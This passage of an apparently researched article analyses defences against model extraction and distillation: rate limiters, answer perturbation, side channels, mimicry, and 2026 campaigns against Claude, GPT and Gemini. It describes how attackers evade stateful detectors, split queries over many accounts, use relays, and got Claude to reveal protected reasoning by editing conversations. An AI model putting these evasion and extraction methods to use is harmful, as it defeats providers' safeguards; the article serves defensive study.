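Slowing a customer down is easy to reverse, which suits a detector that is often wrong. But a cut from 85 to 12 queries an hour, which would only annoy a researcher running a batch overnight, amounts to a ban for a shop whose customers are waiting for replies. A provider could let slowed customers regain full speed by identifying themselves, so that only flagged users have to give up any privacy.

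Of the responses that users can see, a ban does the most harm when applied by mistake, and it achieves little on its own if new accounts are cheap.

### Altered answers

The provider can also keep serving a suspect but make the answers less useful for copying the model. One option is to add noise near the decision boundary, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested. But if the lender flipped three in ten decisions close to its line, three in ten honest borderline applicants would get the wrong decision. The noise also has to stay the same when a query is repeated, or the suspect could average it away.

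Another option, adaptive misinformation, alters only the answers to queries that a detector considers off-distribution. This spares customers with ordinary inputs but gives bad answers to those with unusual ones. Other methods change the confidences but keep the most likely class. This doesn't harm customers who use only the label, but it does little against a copier who trains on labels alone.

QUEEN, the method by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, keeps a running total of how much a series of queries has revealed. It is interesting here because it regards queries far from the boundary as the revealing ones. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, called features, and inputs of the same class form a cluster. QUEEN scores a query by its distance D from the centre of its cluster:

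sensitivity = ½ erfc((D − d̄) / d̄),

where d̄ is the typical distance for the class and erfc is the complementary error function, which falls from 2 to 0 as its argument rises. The sensitivity is 0.92 at the centre, 0.5 at the typical distance and 0.08 at twice that distance. Chen, Zhu and colleagues chose this measure after finding that a classifier trained on images near the cluster centres performed better than one trained on images further out.

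The next steps are as follows:

1. QUEEN treats each query as a small ball in the space of features. For each class, it keeps track of how much of the sensitive region these balls have covered.
2. While the coverage is below a threshold, it slightly blurs the confidences it returns.
3. Above the threshold, it returns confidences designed to make a copy worse. To choose them, the provider trains several stand-in models on parts of its own data and uses them to guess what the unfinished copy would answer. It then picks confidences that would push the copy's parameters in the wrong direction during training.

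This method would affect different honest users than a detector of boundary queries. The broker with borderline applicants would score low, while a large customer with typical inputs in every class would score high and might eventually cross the threshold through heavy use alone. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report better protection than earlier defences for a relatively small loss of accuracy. But they assume that customers care about the full list of confidences, and QUEEN falsifies that list. Their tests included attackers who know about the method and try to reconstruct the original confidences.

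The evidence that a copied model learns more from central images is consistent with the earlier results on large image networks. A limiter that slowed only near-boundary queries would not slow queries that use these images.

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) change the probabilities from which a language model draws each next token. This makes the model's written reasoning much less useful for training a copy, while the model itself stays useful. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, similarly recommend targeted changes to responses when a provider suspects malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

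Altered answers are harder for developers to notice than delays or refusals. A developer who gets an error message knows that something is wrong and can complain, but may unknowingly build on a subtly worse answer. Customers also dislike hidden measures in general. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from AI researchers over what it called a silent downgrade. The company had disclosed this guardrail in a 319-page safety document.

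### What a slowdown gives away

A limiter is itself a classifier, and its users can probe it. An attacker who notices that an account has slowed down learns that something in its recent queries caused this. The weighted bucket reveals even more than a cut-off does. Anyone who knows the price formula can turn a permitted rate r back into a score:

s = (100 / r − 1) / 9

An account limited to 44 queries an hour, for example, has a score of 0.14. A graduated rate limit reveals the equivalent of a precise confidence value, which makes the score's formula much easier to copy than it would be with a cut-off, which reveals only a yes or a no.

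The provider can make it harder to infer scores from the rate limit. It could use only three or four rate limits and update scores once a day, so that an experiment with one account yields a single rough reading a day. It could also randomise the delays. Each measure makes the limiter less accurate or slower to react, and makes it harder for honest users to find out why their software has slowed down.

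Keeping a rule secret matters less when attackers can't gradually adjust their inputs to get around it. Anthropic publishes the conditions under which its interface rejects edited reasoning records, and it tells developers which records it dropped. Knowing these conditions doesn't help anyone get an edited record accepted, whereas the exact weights in a suspicion score would help an attacker stay just below the level at which the rate limit starts to hinder them.

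### What one user can learn about another

Blacklight can also leak private information, because it compares each query with those of all users. Suppose someone opens a new account with a service that reads X-rays and sends it an X-ray. The account has no history, so if the service rejects the image as a near-copy, another user must have sent the same image or a very similar one.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, describe this as a side channel, a leak from a component around the model rather than the model itself. They show that filters which combine information across users can reveal other people's queries, and they name detectors of evasion and model extraction among the filters at risk. The attacker needs only ordinary query access, though the paper assumes that the attacker knows how the filter works.

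Storing fingerprints instead of images protects the queries if someone steals the database, but it doesn't stop an attacker from submitting a guess at another user's query and watching the result of the service's comparison. The attacker needs a good guess, which is easier to make for a published photograph or a standard form than for a long private letter.

A graduated price can leak information in the same way if it rises when a query matches another user's. The leak is smaller if one match changes the price only slightly, or if the service waits for many matches before it reacts. Keeping a separate history for each account would eliminate the leak, but attackers could again evade the limiter by switching accounts. A compromise is to pool histories only among accounts that other evidence already links, such as a shared payment card. Unrelated users' queries then stay separate, and an attacker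 who switches accounts has to keep them from looking connected.

### What providers deployed in autumn 2026

Two large providers described their defences between September and November 2026. Both mainly aimed to protect their models' reasoning, the working that a language model writes before its final answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* of 30 September reports that, in a campaign that began in early July, the operators manipulated conversations so that the model reproduced its protected reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for the link.

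Anthropic announced its results on 12 October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that the data harvested by distillers fell by around 90% to 99%. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of defence.

The outermost layer restricts access to the reasoning. Claude's reasoning reaches customers as encrypted "thinking blocks", which their software sends back with each new turn of a conversation. Anthropic explains that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print a block by editing the earlier part of the conversation. The interface now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if not. This check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it applies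 only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because abuse is most concentrated among new accounts. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and some other models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can have Claude read it, so harvested conversations are much less useful after a ban.

Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten them or change the available tools partway through. They then have to adapt their software or let the service drop the affected blocks, which can considerably increase the output tokens they use.

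A two-stage classifier behind this check looks for attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. If that is a share of requests, a customer who sends a million requests a day could still have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked.

The last layer deters repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get stricter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, provided the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Customers therefore pay for some requests that Anthropic blocked by mistake. If false alarms were spread evenly and blocked requests cost no more than others, this would add less than 0.1% to a bill, but these charges probably fall on a few developers whose legitimate work resembles extraction.

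Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. It gave up what it called meaningful revenue from distillers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens. If volume limits are generous, an account can still collect many answers before even a two-hour ban. At 2,000 answers a minute, the rate allowed on the highest standard tier, it could collect 240,000 in that time.

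OpenAI published a second report in November. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), the company had been banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and it removed whole networks of linked accounts at once. OpenAI said it wanted copiers to get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost, which is also what a rate limiter aims to do. The company shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and it tests its defences using six AI models as attackers.

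Some of these measures depend on a user's pattern of behaviour, and others apply regardless of it:

| Measure | Provider | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in place of full reasoning | OpenAI | Nothing; it applies to everyone |
| Check for edited conversations | Anthropic | A mismatch in a single request |
| Extraction classifier | Anthropic | The content of an attempt |
| Charge for blocked requests | Anthropic | A block by an accurate enough safeguard |
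| Stricter usage limits | Anthropic | Repeated attempts by one account |
| Bans on accounts and networks | Both | Past behaviour and links between accounts |

Only the stricter usage limits are fully pattern-based rate limits. They respond to repeated attempts at a specific forbidden act, which are much better evidence of bad intent than a near-boundary or synthetic query.

Anthropic hasn't said how much each layer contributed to the 90% to 99% fall in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. The restrictions on reasoning probably account for much of it, because the figure measures reasoning tokens and Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) ties the fall to those restrictions. The figure also can't include harvesting that Anthropic doesn't recognise.

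Distillers can still collect final answers and summaries, so a 99% fall in extracted reasoning doesn't make copies 99% worse. In Anthropic's evaluation, as 许 reports, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill. A model trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%, which is 8.6 points lower. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on cybersecurity tests, and copies trained on full reasoning generally did better there too, as 新智元 reports. Summaries and answers are part of the normal service, so a provider that wants to protect them as well has to rely on telling copiers from customers.

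## Imitating ordinary traffic

Telling copiers from customers gets harder when the copiers try to look like customers. Mimicry means shaping an attack's queries so that they resemble ordinary traffic. An attacker can do this in three main ways, each with its own price:

| Form of mimicry | What the attacker does | What the attacker gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Natural inputs only | Sends real photographs or texts and never artificial ones | The freedom to query the most informative points, and the effort of finding relevant data |
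| Cover queries | Hides each useful query among harmless ones | Time and money, because the harmless queries count too |
| Ordinary-looking useful queries | Picks or designs useful queries that pass as normal | Some of the information in each answer, and often some accuracy |

Quiring and colleagues' attackers used cover queries. Liu and colleagues' attackers picked useful queries that looked ordinary and lost about nine points of accuracy.

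### Mimicry before machine learning

The idea comes from research on programs that detect break-ins on a computer. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested one called pH, which monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system (for example, to open a file). It learns which runs of six consecutive calls occur in normal use and then counts unfamiliar runs. pH is also an early pattern-based rate limiter, because it slows programs down as unfamiliar runs accumulate. If m runs among the last 128 calls are unfamiliar, it delays the next call by 2ᵐ time units, so ten unfamiliar runs make the delay about a thousand times longer.

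Wagner and Soto compare the set of all call sequences that the detector accepts with the set of all those that do the damage the attacker wants. Mimicry is possible if the two sets overlap. Attackers can enlarge the second set by adding calls that have no effect, and almost every kind of call has a harmless version.

Wagner and Soto took an existing attack on a file server and searched for a version that pH would accept. The first search found nothing, because three of the attack's calls didn't fit any behaviour that pH had recorded. Without those calls, the attacker could no longer type commands on the machine and was limited to one fixed action, creating an administrator account. The next search found an accepted sequence of 135 calls, eight of which carried out the attack. They didn't run the modified attack, but they confirmed that a stricter system related to pH would accept the sequence.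 They tested only one attack on one program, so their result is little evidence of how often mimicry would succeed.

An attacker gives up almost nothing by making the 127 extra calls on a hijacked computer. Padding is a bigger sacrifice with a commercial model, where extra queries cost money and use up the rate limit.

Wagner and Soto advise defenders to keep the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, because every unnecessary entry gives attackers more behaviour to imitate. A model provider could do this by comparing each account with its own past, or with similar customers, instead of with all traffic. But a narrow record causes more false alarms when an honest customer launches a new product.

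### Copying with natural photographs

An attacker who sends only unaltered photographs avoids detectors that look for near-copies or artificial inputs. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, tested how well an image classifier can be copied this way. Their attacker didn't know what the target model's classes meant. It sent randomly chosen photographs from a public collection, recorded the model's confidence in every class, and trained a copy on the results. The copy started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

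| What the model classifies | Original's accuracy | Copy from the original's training images | Copy from 60,000 ImageNet photographs | Copy from 60,000 OpenImages photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of everyday object | 78.8% | 82.6% (23,300 images) | 75.4% | 73.6% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 70.3% (6,000 images) | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 74.9% | 74.4% (14,300 images) | 66.5% | 69.9% |
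| Five stages of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 54.3% (34,100 images) | 47.7% | 47.0% |

The copies made from general photographs reached 81% to 96% of the original's accuracy. The bird classifier's result is surprising because only about 1% of its species are also ImageNet classes, so its copy learned mostly from guesses about pictures that showed none of those species. Presumably the confidence scores still revealed which visual features the original associated with each species.

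Relevant photographs produced a better copy with fewer queries. The bird classifier's own 6,000 training images worked better than ten times as many general photographs. An outsider's bird photographs might work less well, because the original classifier has already learned the right answers for its training images.

Orekondy and colleagues also wrote a program that learned from the answers which kinds of photograph to send next. They tested it on a pool of 2.2 million images that included the original model's training data. Favouring images that the original classified with high confidence worked best. For birds, this strategy needed 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy that random choice reached with 60,000. Favouring images classified with low confidence worked less well, because most of them were irrelevant. When the pool held only general photographs, choosing among them helped little.

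Giving less detailed answers hindered this kind of copying only moderately. For the classifier of everyday objects, rounding confidences to two decimals left the copy with 99% of the accuracy it had with exact confidences. Returning only the top label left it with 76% to 84% of that accuracy.

They also copied a commercial face-analysis service for about $30 in query fees. The copy was 76% to 82% as accurate as the service on test images. General photographs would have been useless because the service returned nothing for a picture without a face, but public collections contain hundreds of thousands of faces.

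*D-ADD* (2025) reports that attacks that alter seed images produce less accurate copies than other attacks. Attacks that use generated images need far more queries than those that use photographs, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). Knockoff Nets is still a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two extraction attacks.

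Natural photographs can still differ from a model's ordinary traffic. The filter that Atli and colleagues built caught nearly all the general photographs sent to a classifier of eye scans, so someone who wants to copy a model while passing as a customer needs real data of the kind customers send. Someone who has enough of that data gains little from near-boundary or synthetic queries when copying a large image model.

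### Learning from refusals

An attacker who wants a particular image misclassified can't switch to unrelated photographs, because the search has to stay close to that image. The attacker can still try to space the queries so that a stateful detector doesn't recognise them as a series. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues tested this against four defences: Chen and colleagues' detector, Blacklight, the fingerprint method PIHA, and a detector that protects a malware classifier for industrial devices.

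Researchers adapted six existing evasion attacks to make use of refusals. A refusal shows that a query was too similar to an earlier one, so the attacks use refusals to estimate how far apart queries must be to be accepted, and then keep them only slightly further apart than that. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector is in use.

Three of the defences refuse individual queries. Feng and colleagues ran every attack against each pairing of a classifier with one of these defences, using 100 inputs and at most 100,000 queries per input. The second column below shows the success rate of the best unadapted attack. The last column gives averages over successful attempts only.

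| Classifier and defence | Best unadapted attack | Weakest adapted attack | Best adapted attack | Queries for the best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blacklight | 0% | 81% | 99% | 1,540 |
| CIFAR-10, PIHA | 29% | 67% | 99% | 191 |
| ImageNet, Blacklight | 0% | 38% | 100% | 10,551 |
| ImageNet, PIHA | 28% | 46% | 100% | 1,892 |
| Celebrity faces, Blacklight | 0% | 73% | 100% | 7,719 |
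| Celebrity faces, PIHA | 39% | 70% | 100% | 175 |
| Malware, industrial detector | 91% | 30% | 100% | 615 |

Some of the attacks succeed with any wrong answer while others need a particular one, which explains part of the variation in query counts. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and at least one succeeded 99% of the time against every defence.

The disguise also added little to the cost of an attack. The best attack on CIFAR-10 with Blacklight needs about 900 queries when there is no defence, and spacing them out made it only 1.7 times as long. Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra cost ranged from less than $1 to about $18 across the various attacks, at typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries.

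Chen and colleagues' detector closes accounts, so the attackers used the unadapted methods and switched accounts after every ban. They succeeded in at least 98% of cases and needed 2 to 21 accounts on average. The attacks in Chen and colleagues' own tests had set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, but newer attacks set off fewer because they need far fewer queries.

Feng and colleagues then tried to repair the defences:

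- They made Blacklight stricter. False alarms on about a million images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because the attackers simply spaced their queries further apart.
- They changed how Blacklight makes its fingerprints while keeping false alarms at 0.2%. Each attack still succeeded in at least 80% of cases.
- They replaced the fingerprints with two common image hashes. One of the adapted attacks succeeded 99% and 96% of the time.
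- They combined Blacklight with PIHA, and one attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

They also considered returning random labels instead of refusals, which would give the attacker less to learn from. But an attacker might recognise random answers by their distribution, and an honest user who sent the same picture twice could get a wrong label.

These attacks depend on immediate feedback about individual queries, and a limiter that updates its scores once a day would withhold that feedback. Feng and colleagues didn't test such a limiter. It might react too late, because 1,540 queries take only 18 hours at the 85 an hour that the example limiter allowed a typical firm.

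### Queries that look random

Feng and colleagues' attackers beat particular detectors. In learning theory, *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) shows that, for some kinds of model, a learner can choose informative queries that no efficient detector can distinguish from random ones. The paper starts with the example of a biologist whose laboratory experiments are visible to everyone, and who wants to learn from them without letting anyone else do so. It also applies the idea to model extraction, where the provider is the onlooker.

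In covert learning, an observer sees every query and every answer. Canetti and Karchmer require that an efficient program with access only to random labelled examples could forge a record of queries and answers that no efficient program could distinguish from the real one. (A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's size.) The observer therefore learns no more from the real record than from random examples, though it can't be kept from learning anything, because the answers themselves are information. The learner can learn more from the record because only the learner knows how the queries were made. Covert learning matters only for models that nobody can learn efficiently from random examples, since someone copying any other model could just send random inputs.

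Parity functions show how this can work. Suppose a model takes six bits and has three secret positions, the first, third and sixth. It returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are ones, and 0 otherwise. The query 100000 reveals whether the first position is secret, and five similar queries reveal the rest. Such queries don't look random at all, so the learner disguises them by adding random inputs bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0:

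| Query | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First random input | 011010 | 1 |
| Second random input | 110101 | 0 |
| 100000 plus both random inputs | 001111 | 0 |

For a parity function, the answer to a sum of inputs is the sum of their answers. The learner can add the three answers, 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, to get the answer to 100000 without sending that input. Because the answer is 1, the learner knows that the first position is one of the secret positions.

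With only three short inputs, an observer could try all the combinations. In the real construction, the learner combines many random inputs of n bits each and flips a few bits of the result. Distinguishing these queries from random strings would mean solving learning parity with noise (LPN), a problem for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Some encryption schemes rely on the difficulty of the same problem.

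Canetti and Karchmer prove three main results about covert learning. In all three, the random examples have uniformly distributed inputs, as if a coin flip had decided each bit.

| Target | What the learner recovers | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A parity function that sometimes answers wrongly | The secret positions | LPN is hard even when the noise is light |
| Any yes-or-no function of n bits | The parities of a few bits (on the order of log n) that match it noticeably better than chance | Standard LPN is hard even for algorithms with sub-exponential running time |
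| Any yes-or-no function of n bits | A copy nearly as accurate as the best decision tree of moderate size | The same |

In the first result, each position of an n-bit input is secret with probability 1/√n, and each answer is wrong with the same probability. A 10,000-bit input would have about 100 secret positions, and about 1% of answers would be wrong. Without errors, the problem would be easy, because anyone could find the secret positions from random examples by solving linear equations. The third result matters most for extraction, since companies do use decision trees.

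Canetti and Karchmer also extend the method to cover an observer who can falsify the answers. The learner then needs some random examples with genuine answers, and it mixes in test queries that look the same as the useful ones. An observer can't reliably falsify the useful answers without getting caught on the tests, so altering a suspect's answers wouldn't reliably counter covert learning.

### What this means for a provider

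Karchmer applies these ideas to model extraction in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defence tries to detect copying from the distribution of a user's queries, as most of the detectors described so far do. Karchmer calls such a defence complete if honest users can query the model freely, and sound if it stops attackers from copying the model.

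There is a simple argument that a defence with both properties would provide real security. Suppose honest users send random inputs and the monitor stops anyone whose queries look different. An attacker can then learn only from random examples. If no efficient algorithm can learn the model from them, nobody can copy it efficiently.

This argument fails for covert learning, because a query can look random and still carry more information than a random one. If LPN is hard, the theorem implies that no efficient program can distinguish covert learners from honest users who send uniformly random inputs. A monitor therefore can't flag 90% of the learners but only 1% of those users. Its detection rate has to be almost equal to its false-alarm rate, whatever threshold it uses. Similarly, a graduated limiter could slow covert learners only by slowing those users just as much. The provider's knowledge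 of its own model doesn't help, because the guarantee also covers observers with extra information about the target.

However, these conditions are far from those of most real services, whose honest customers don't send random bits. If the loan classifier took its inputs as strings of bits, most random strings would describe absurd applicants, and a detector of off-distribution queries would catch them immediately. Masking also relies on adding inputs together, and the sum of two plausible loan applications, or of two English sentences, is rarely another one. The theorems don't cover neural networks or natural-language traffic, and the hardness of LPN is an unproved assumption. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro et al., 2025) has since applied the framework to learning from quantum data, which is no closer to a chatbot's traffic.

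The proofs also assume an observer who sees only queries and answers. A provider can check payment details and internet addresses too, or give every user less revealing answers. The proofs don't show that covert copying takes few queries. To mask even one query of n bits, the learner first requests n random examples, and an algorithm whose running time counts as efficient in theory can still need more queries than a volume limit allows.

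### When imitation is expensive enough

A detector can benefit a provider even if it never catches an attacker who imitates ordinary traffic well. If the attacker has to send ten queries to hide one, the attack takes ten times as long. Dziedzic and colleagues' puzzles rest on similar reasoning.

Suppose an attack in the loan example needs 50,000 useful queries from one account. The weighted token bucket would allow an attacker who imitated ordinary traffic perfectly 85 queries an hour, the typical firm's rate, and an attacker with no disguise 12 an hour, the prober's rate.

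| Attacker's choice | Queries sent | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise, and the detector misses the attack | 50,000 | 25 days |
| Disguise with 1.7 times as many queries | 85,000 | 42 days |
| Disguise with 3.3 times as many queries | 165,000 | 81 days |
| Disguise with 10 times as many queries | 500,000 | 246 days |
| No disguise, and the limiter slows the account | 50,000 | 171 days |

A sensible attacker will either disguise its queries or accept the penalty for detection, whichever slows the attack less, so the limiter can force only the smaller of the two slowdowns. The penalty here slows an attack about sevenfold, so a disguise that slows it tenfold isn't worth using. A harsher penalty would force attackers to use slower disguises, but it would also hurt the honest users whom the detector flags by mistake.

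The number of extra queries needed to disguise an attack depends on the detector. Feng and colleagues' spacing added only 70% to the queries in the case where they compared it with an undefended model. Perfectly placed cover queries would multiply the total by 3.3 against Quiring and colleagues' detector, and Juuti and colleagues estimated that PRADA forces attackers to add 3 to 10 dummy queries for each useful one. Even a tenfold increase may not deter an attacker who cares only about money. At $1.50 per thousand queries, going from 50,000 queries to 500,000 raises the cost from $75 to $750. The delay from sending more queries is a stronger deterrent, especially if the model will soon be out of date, but an attacker can shorten it by opening more accounts.

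The defender's argument fails when the ordinary-looking queries are useful to the copier. A copier with real photographs of birds doesn't need to disguise the queries, because every one looks normal and helps train the copy. The same is true of someone who copies a language model's programming skill by asking ordinary programming questions. Only the volume limit slows these attacks. The 60,000 queries that Orekondy and colleagues used for each copy would take a month at the typical firm's rate.

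## One attack spread over many accounts

An attacker who spread those 60,000 queries over 30 accounts would finish in a day instead of a month. Stricter limits for suspicious accounts have the same weakness. Suppose an attacker wants 50,000 answers within ten days. At the typical firm's 85 queries an hour, they need three accounts. If the limiter detects the attack and allows each account only 12 queries an hour, they need 18, which is a deterrent only if accounts are hard to get.

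Accounts are often cheap. *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, 2026) describes a seller on Telegram who offered access to Claude at six cents on the dollar, and links such prices to accounts created fraudulently in bulk. The May issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes software that pools accounts with several AI providers, and other tools that automatically register new accounts and rely on free trials.

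### Why splitting hides the pattern

Splitting an attack also weakens the evidence that a pattern-based limit relies on. Suppose a detector gives every query a suspicion score with a standard deviation of 1, and attack queries score 0.1 higher than ordinary ones on average. The total for n attack queries is on average 0.1 × n higher than normal, while chance moves it up or down by about √n. Now suppose the attack needs 10,000 queries, and the service has 10,000 accounts that normally send 100 queries each. The attacker can send all the queries from one account, or send 100 from each of 100 accounts to match normal use.

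| What the provider adds up | Queries | Excess score | Chance variation | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account that sends the whole attack | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| One of the 100 attacking accounts | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| All 10,000 accounts | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Exactly the 100 attacking accounts | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector that judges each account separately would flag about 9 of the 100 attacking accounts and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. Adding up the traffic from all 10,000 accounts works no better. The provider can detect the attack only if it adds up the traffic from the 100 attacking accounts, and there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 accounts from 10,000.

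The provider can narrow down which accounts to group together using evidence from outside the queries, such as shared payment cards, or it can try to identify the group from the queries themselves. Public reports from 2026 mostly describe the first approach.

### The campaigns of 2026

Most of the public record comes from the companies whose models were the targets. Anthropic followed its February post with *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in September, and Google Threat Intelligence Group described one campaign in the February issue of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In an April memo, the White House also accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Outsiders can't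 inspect the queries, so the descriptions in this table are the accusers' own.

| Reported by | Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | What the queries were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | 16 million | About 24,000 | Synthetic prompts in many variations |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February | Unnamed, aimed at Gemini's reasoning | Over 100,000 | Not given | A wide range of tasks in languages other than English |
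| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | 151 million from May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak | Programming and other long tasks, all with one fixed instruction |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot's relay | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | Real customers' requests |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 | Real users' conversations, sent again |

None of these campaigns seems to have copied a model by searching for its decision boundaries. The closest any came was a test that an unnamed laboratory ran before a larger campaign. Anthropic says the laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning, and then used the techniques that had worked. The laboratory varied its queries systematically to get past a safeguard, as in an evasion attack. A limiter that reacts to repeated failures might have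 stopped the laboratory at this stage, unless the test was also spread over many accounts.

The other synthetic campaigns stood out through repetition. A typical prompt from the February report told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might send one such prompt, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, or write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. In Alibaba's campaign, every request included the same instruction. A fixed instruction isn't suspicious in one account, because every support chatbot has one, but thousands of supposedly unrelated customers have no obvious reason to share it.

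Anthropic cites the volume, structure and focus of the prompts as signs of distillation, but it identified the laboratories mainly from the technical details of requests. Those details led Anthropic to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, the campaign's timing also matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

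How the later campaigns were detected is less clear. Khilar writes that the fixed prompt linked Alibaba's accounts. Anthropic reports that Alibaba added the prompt but doesn't say that it exposed the accounts. Describing its methods in general, Anthropic says it finds accounts on proxy networks through metadata and irregular activity, then tries to trace them to one organisation instead of banning them one by one. Google Threat Intelligence Group says its systems recognised the Gemini campaign in real time but doesn't name the signals they used.

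Volume per account was a weak clue even in the largest campaign, Alibaba's. At the peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, its accounts averaged about 850 each, or one every 100 seconds, which a busy chatbot would easily exceed.

Banning accounts often just moved the traffic elsewhere. Anthropic says that Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and quickly switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several laboratories were using the same supplier. Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, rotated through 273 accounts in a ten-day campaign. It later gave up on Claude Fable, which had stricter safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a model from another US company.

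The September advisory describes the same behaviour across the industry. NSA, CISA and FBI say six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China) extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies sent requests directly, through cloud platforms and through resellers that strip out information about the user. When a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The agencies also say the companies check the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures, and this checking would make altered answers less effective. They recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records, since each may see only part of a campaign.

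### Relays

A relay forwards real users' requests to a model and may keep the answers for training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's replies as if its Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges. There were 300,000 requests, about six per account per day. A limit strict enough to affect these accounts would cut off most ordinary users.

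An attacker who mimics ordinary traffic usually has to send more queries or accept lower accuracy, but a relay avoids both problems. Its queries come from ordinary people who want real work done, so they look normal and are useful for training. Relays can also hide synthetic queries. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The customers' requests work like the cover queries in Quiring and colleagues' tests, except that the customers pay for them.

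Some copiers choose which requests to forward or replay. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek relayed requests from selected users of programming tools, and Xiaomi saved users' conversations with its MiMo models and later sent them to Claude, mostly as a free trial of one of those models was ending. This selection might be detectable, because these requests would concentrate on valuable work more than ordinary traffic does.

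A laboratory can also get a model's outputs without querying it. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax used a shell company to run a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A rate limit can slow the accounts that produce transcripts, but not a laboratory that buys old ones.

### Finding accounts that move together

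Khilar, an independent researcher, asked whether a provider could find a campaign from the queries alone if the attackers had removed every other link between their accounts. The test used WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each scrambled internet address as an account. Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with colluding ones in weekly populations of 101 to 364 accounts.

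The monitor works like this:

1. It converts every query into a vector, as Liu and colleagues' detector does, and summarises each account's queries for the week as a profile of topics.
2. It subtracts the average profile of ordinary traffic in the previous four weeks, and rescales the result so that common variations count for less. What remains is the account's deviation from normal.
3. It searches for a group of accounts with similar deviations.
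4. It scores the group. The score is high if the group's queries concentrate on a broad topic without being near-copies of one another.
5. It raises the alarm if the score is above the 99th percentile of scores from past weeks.

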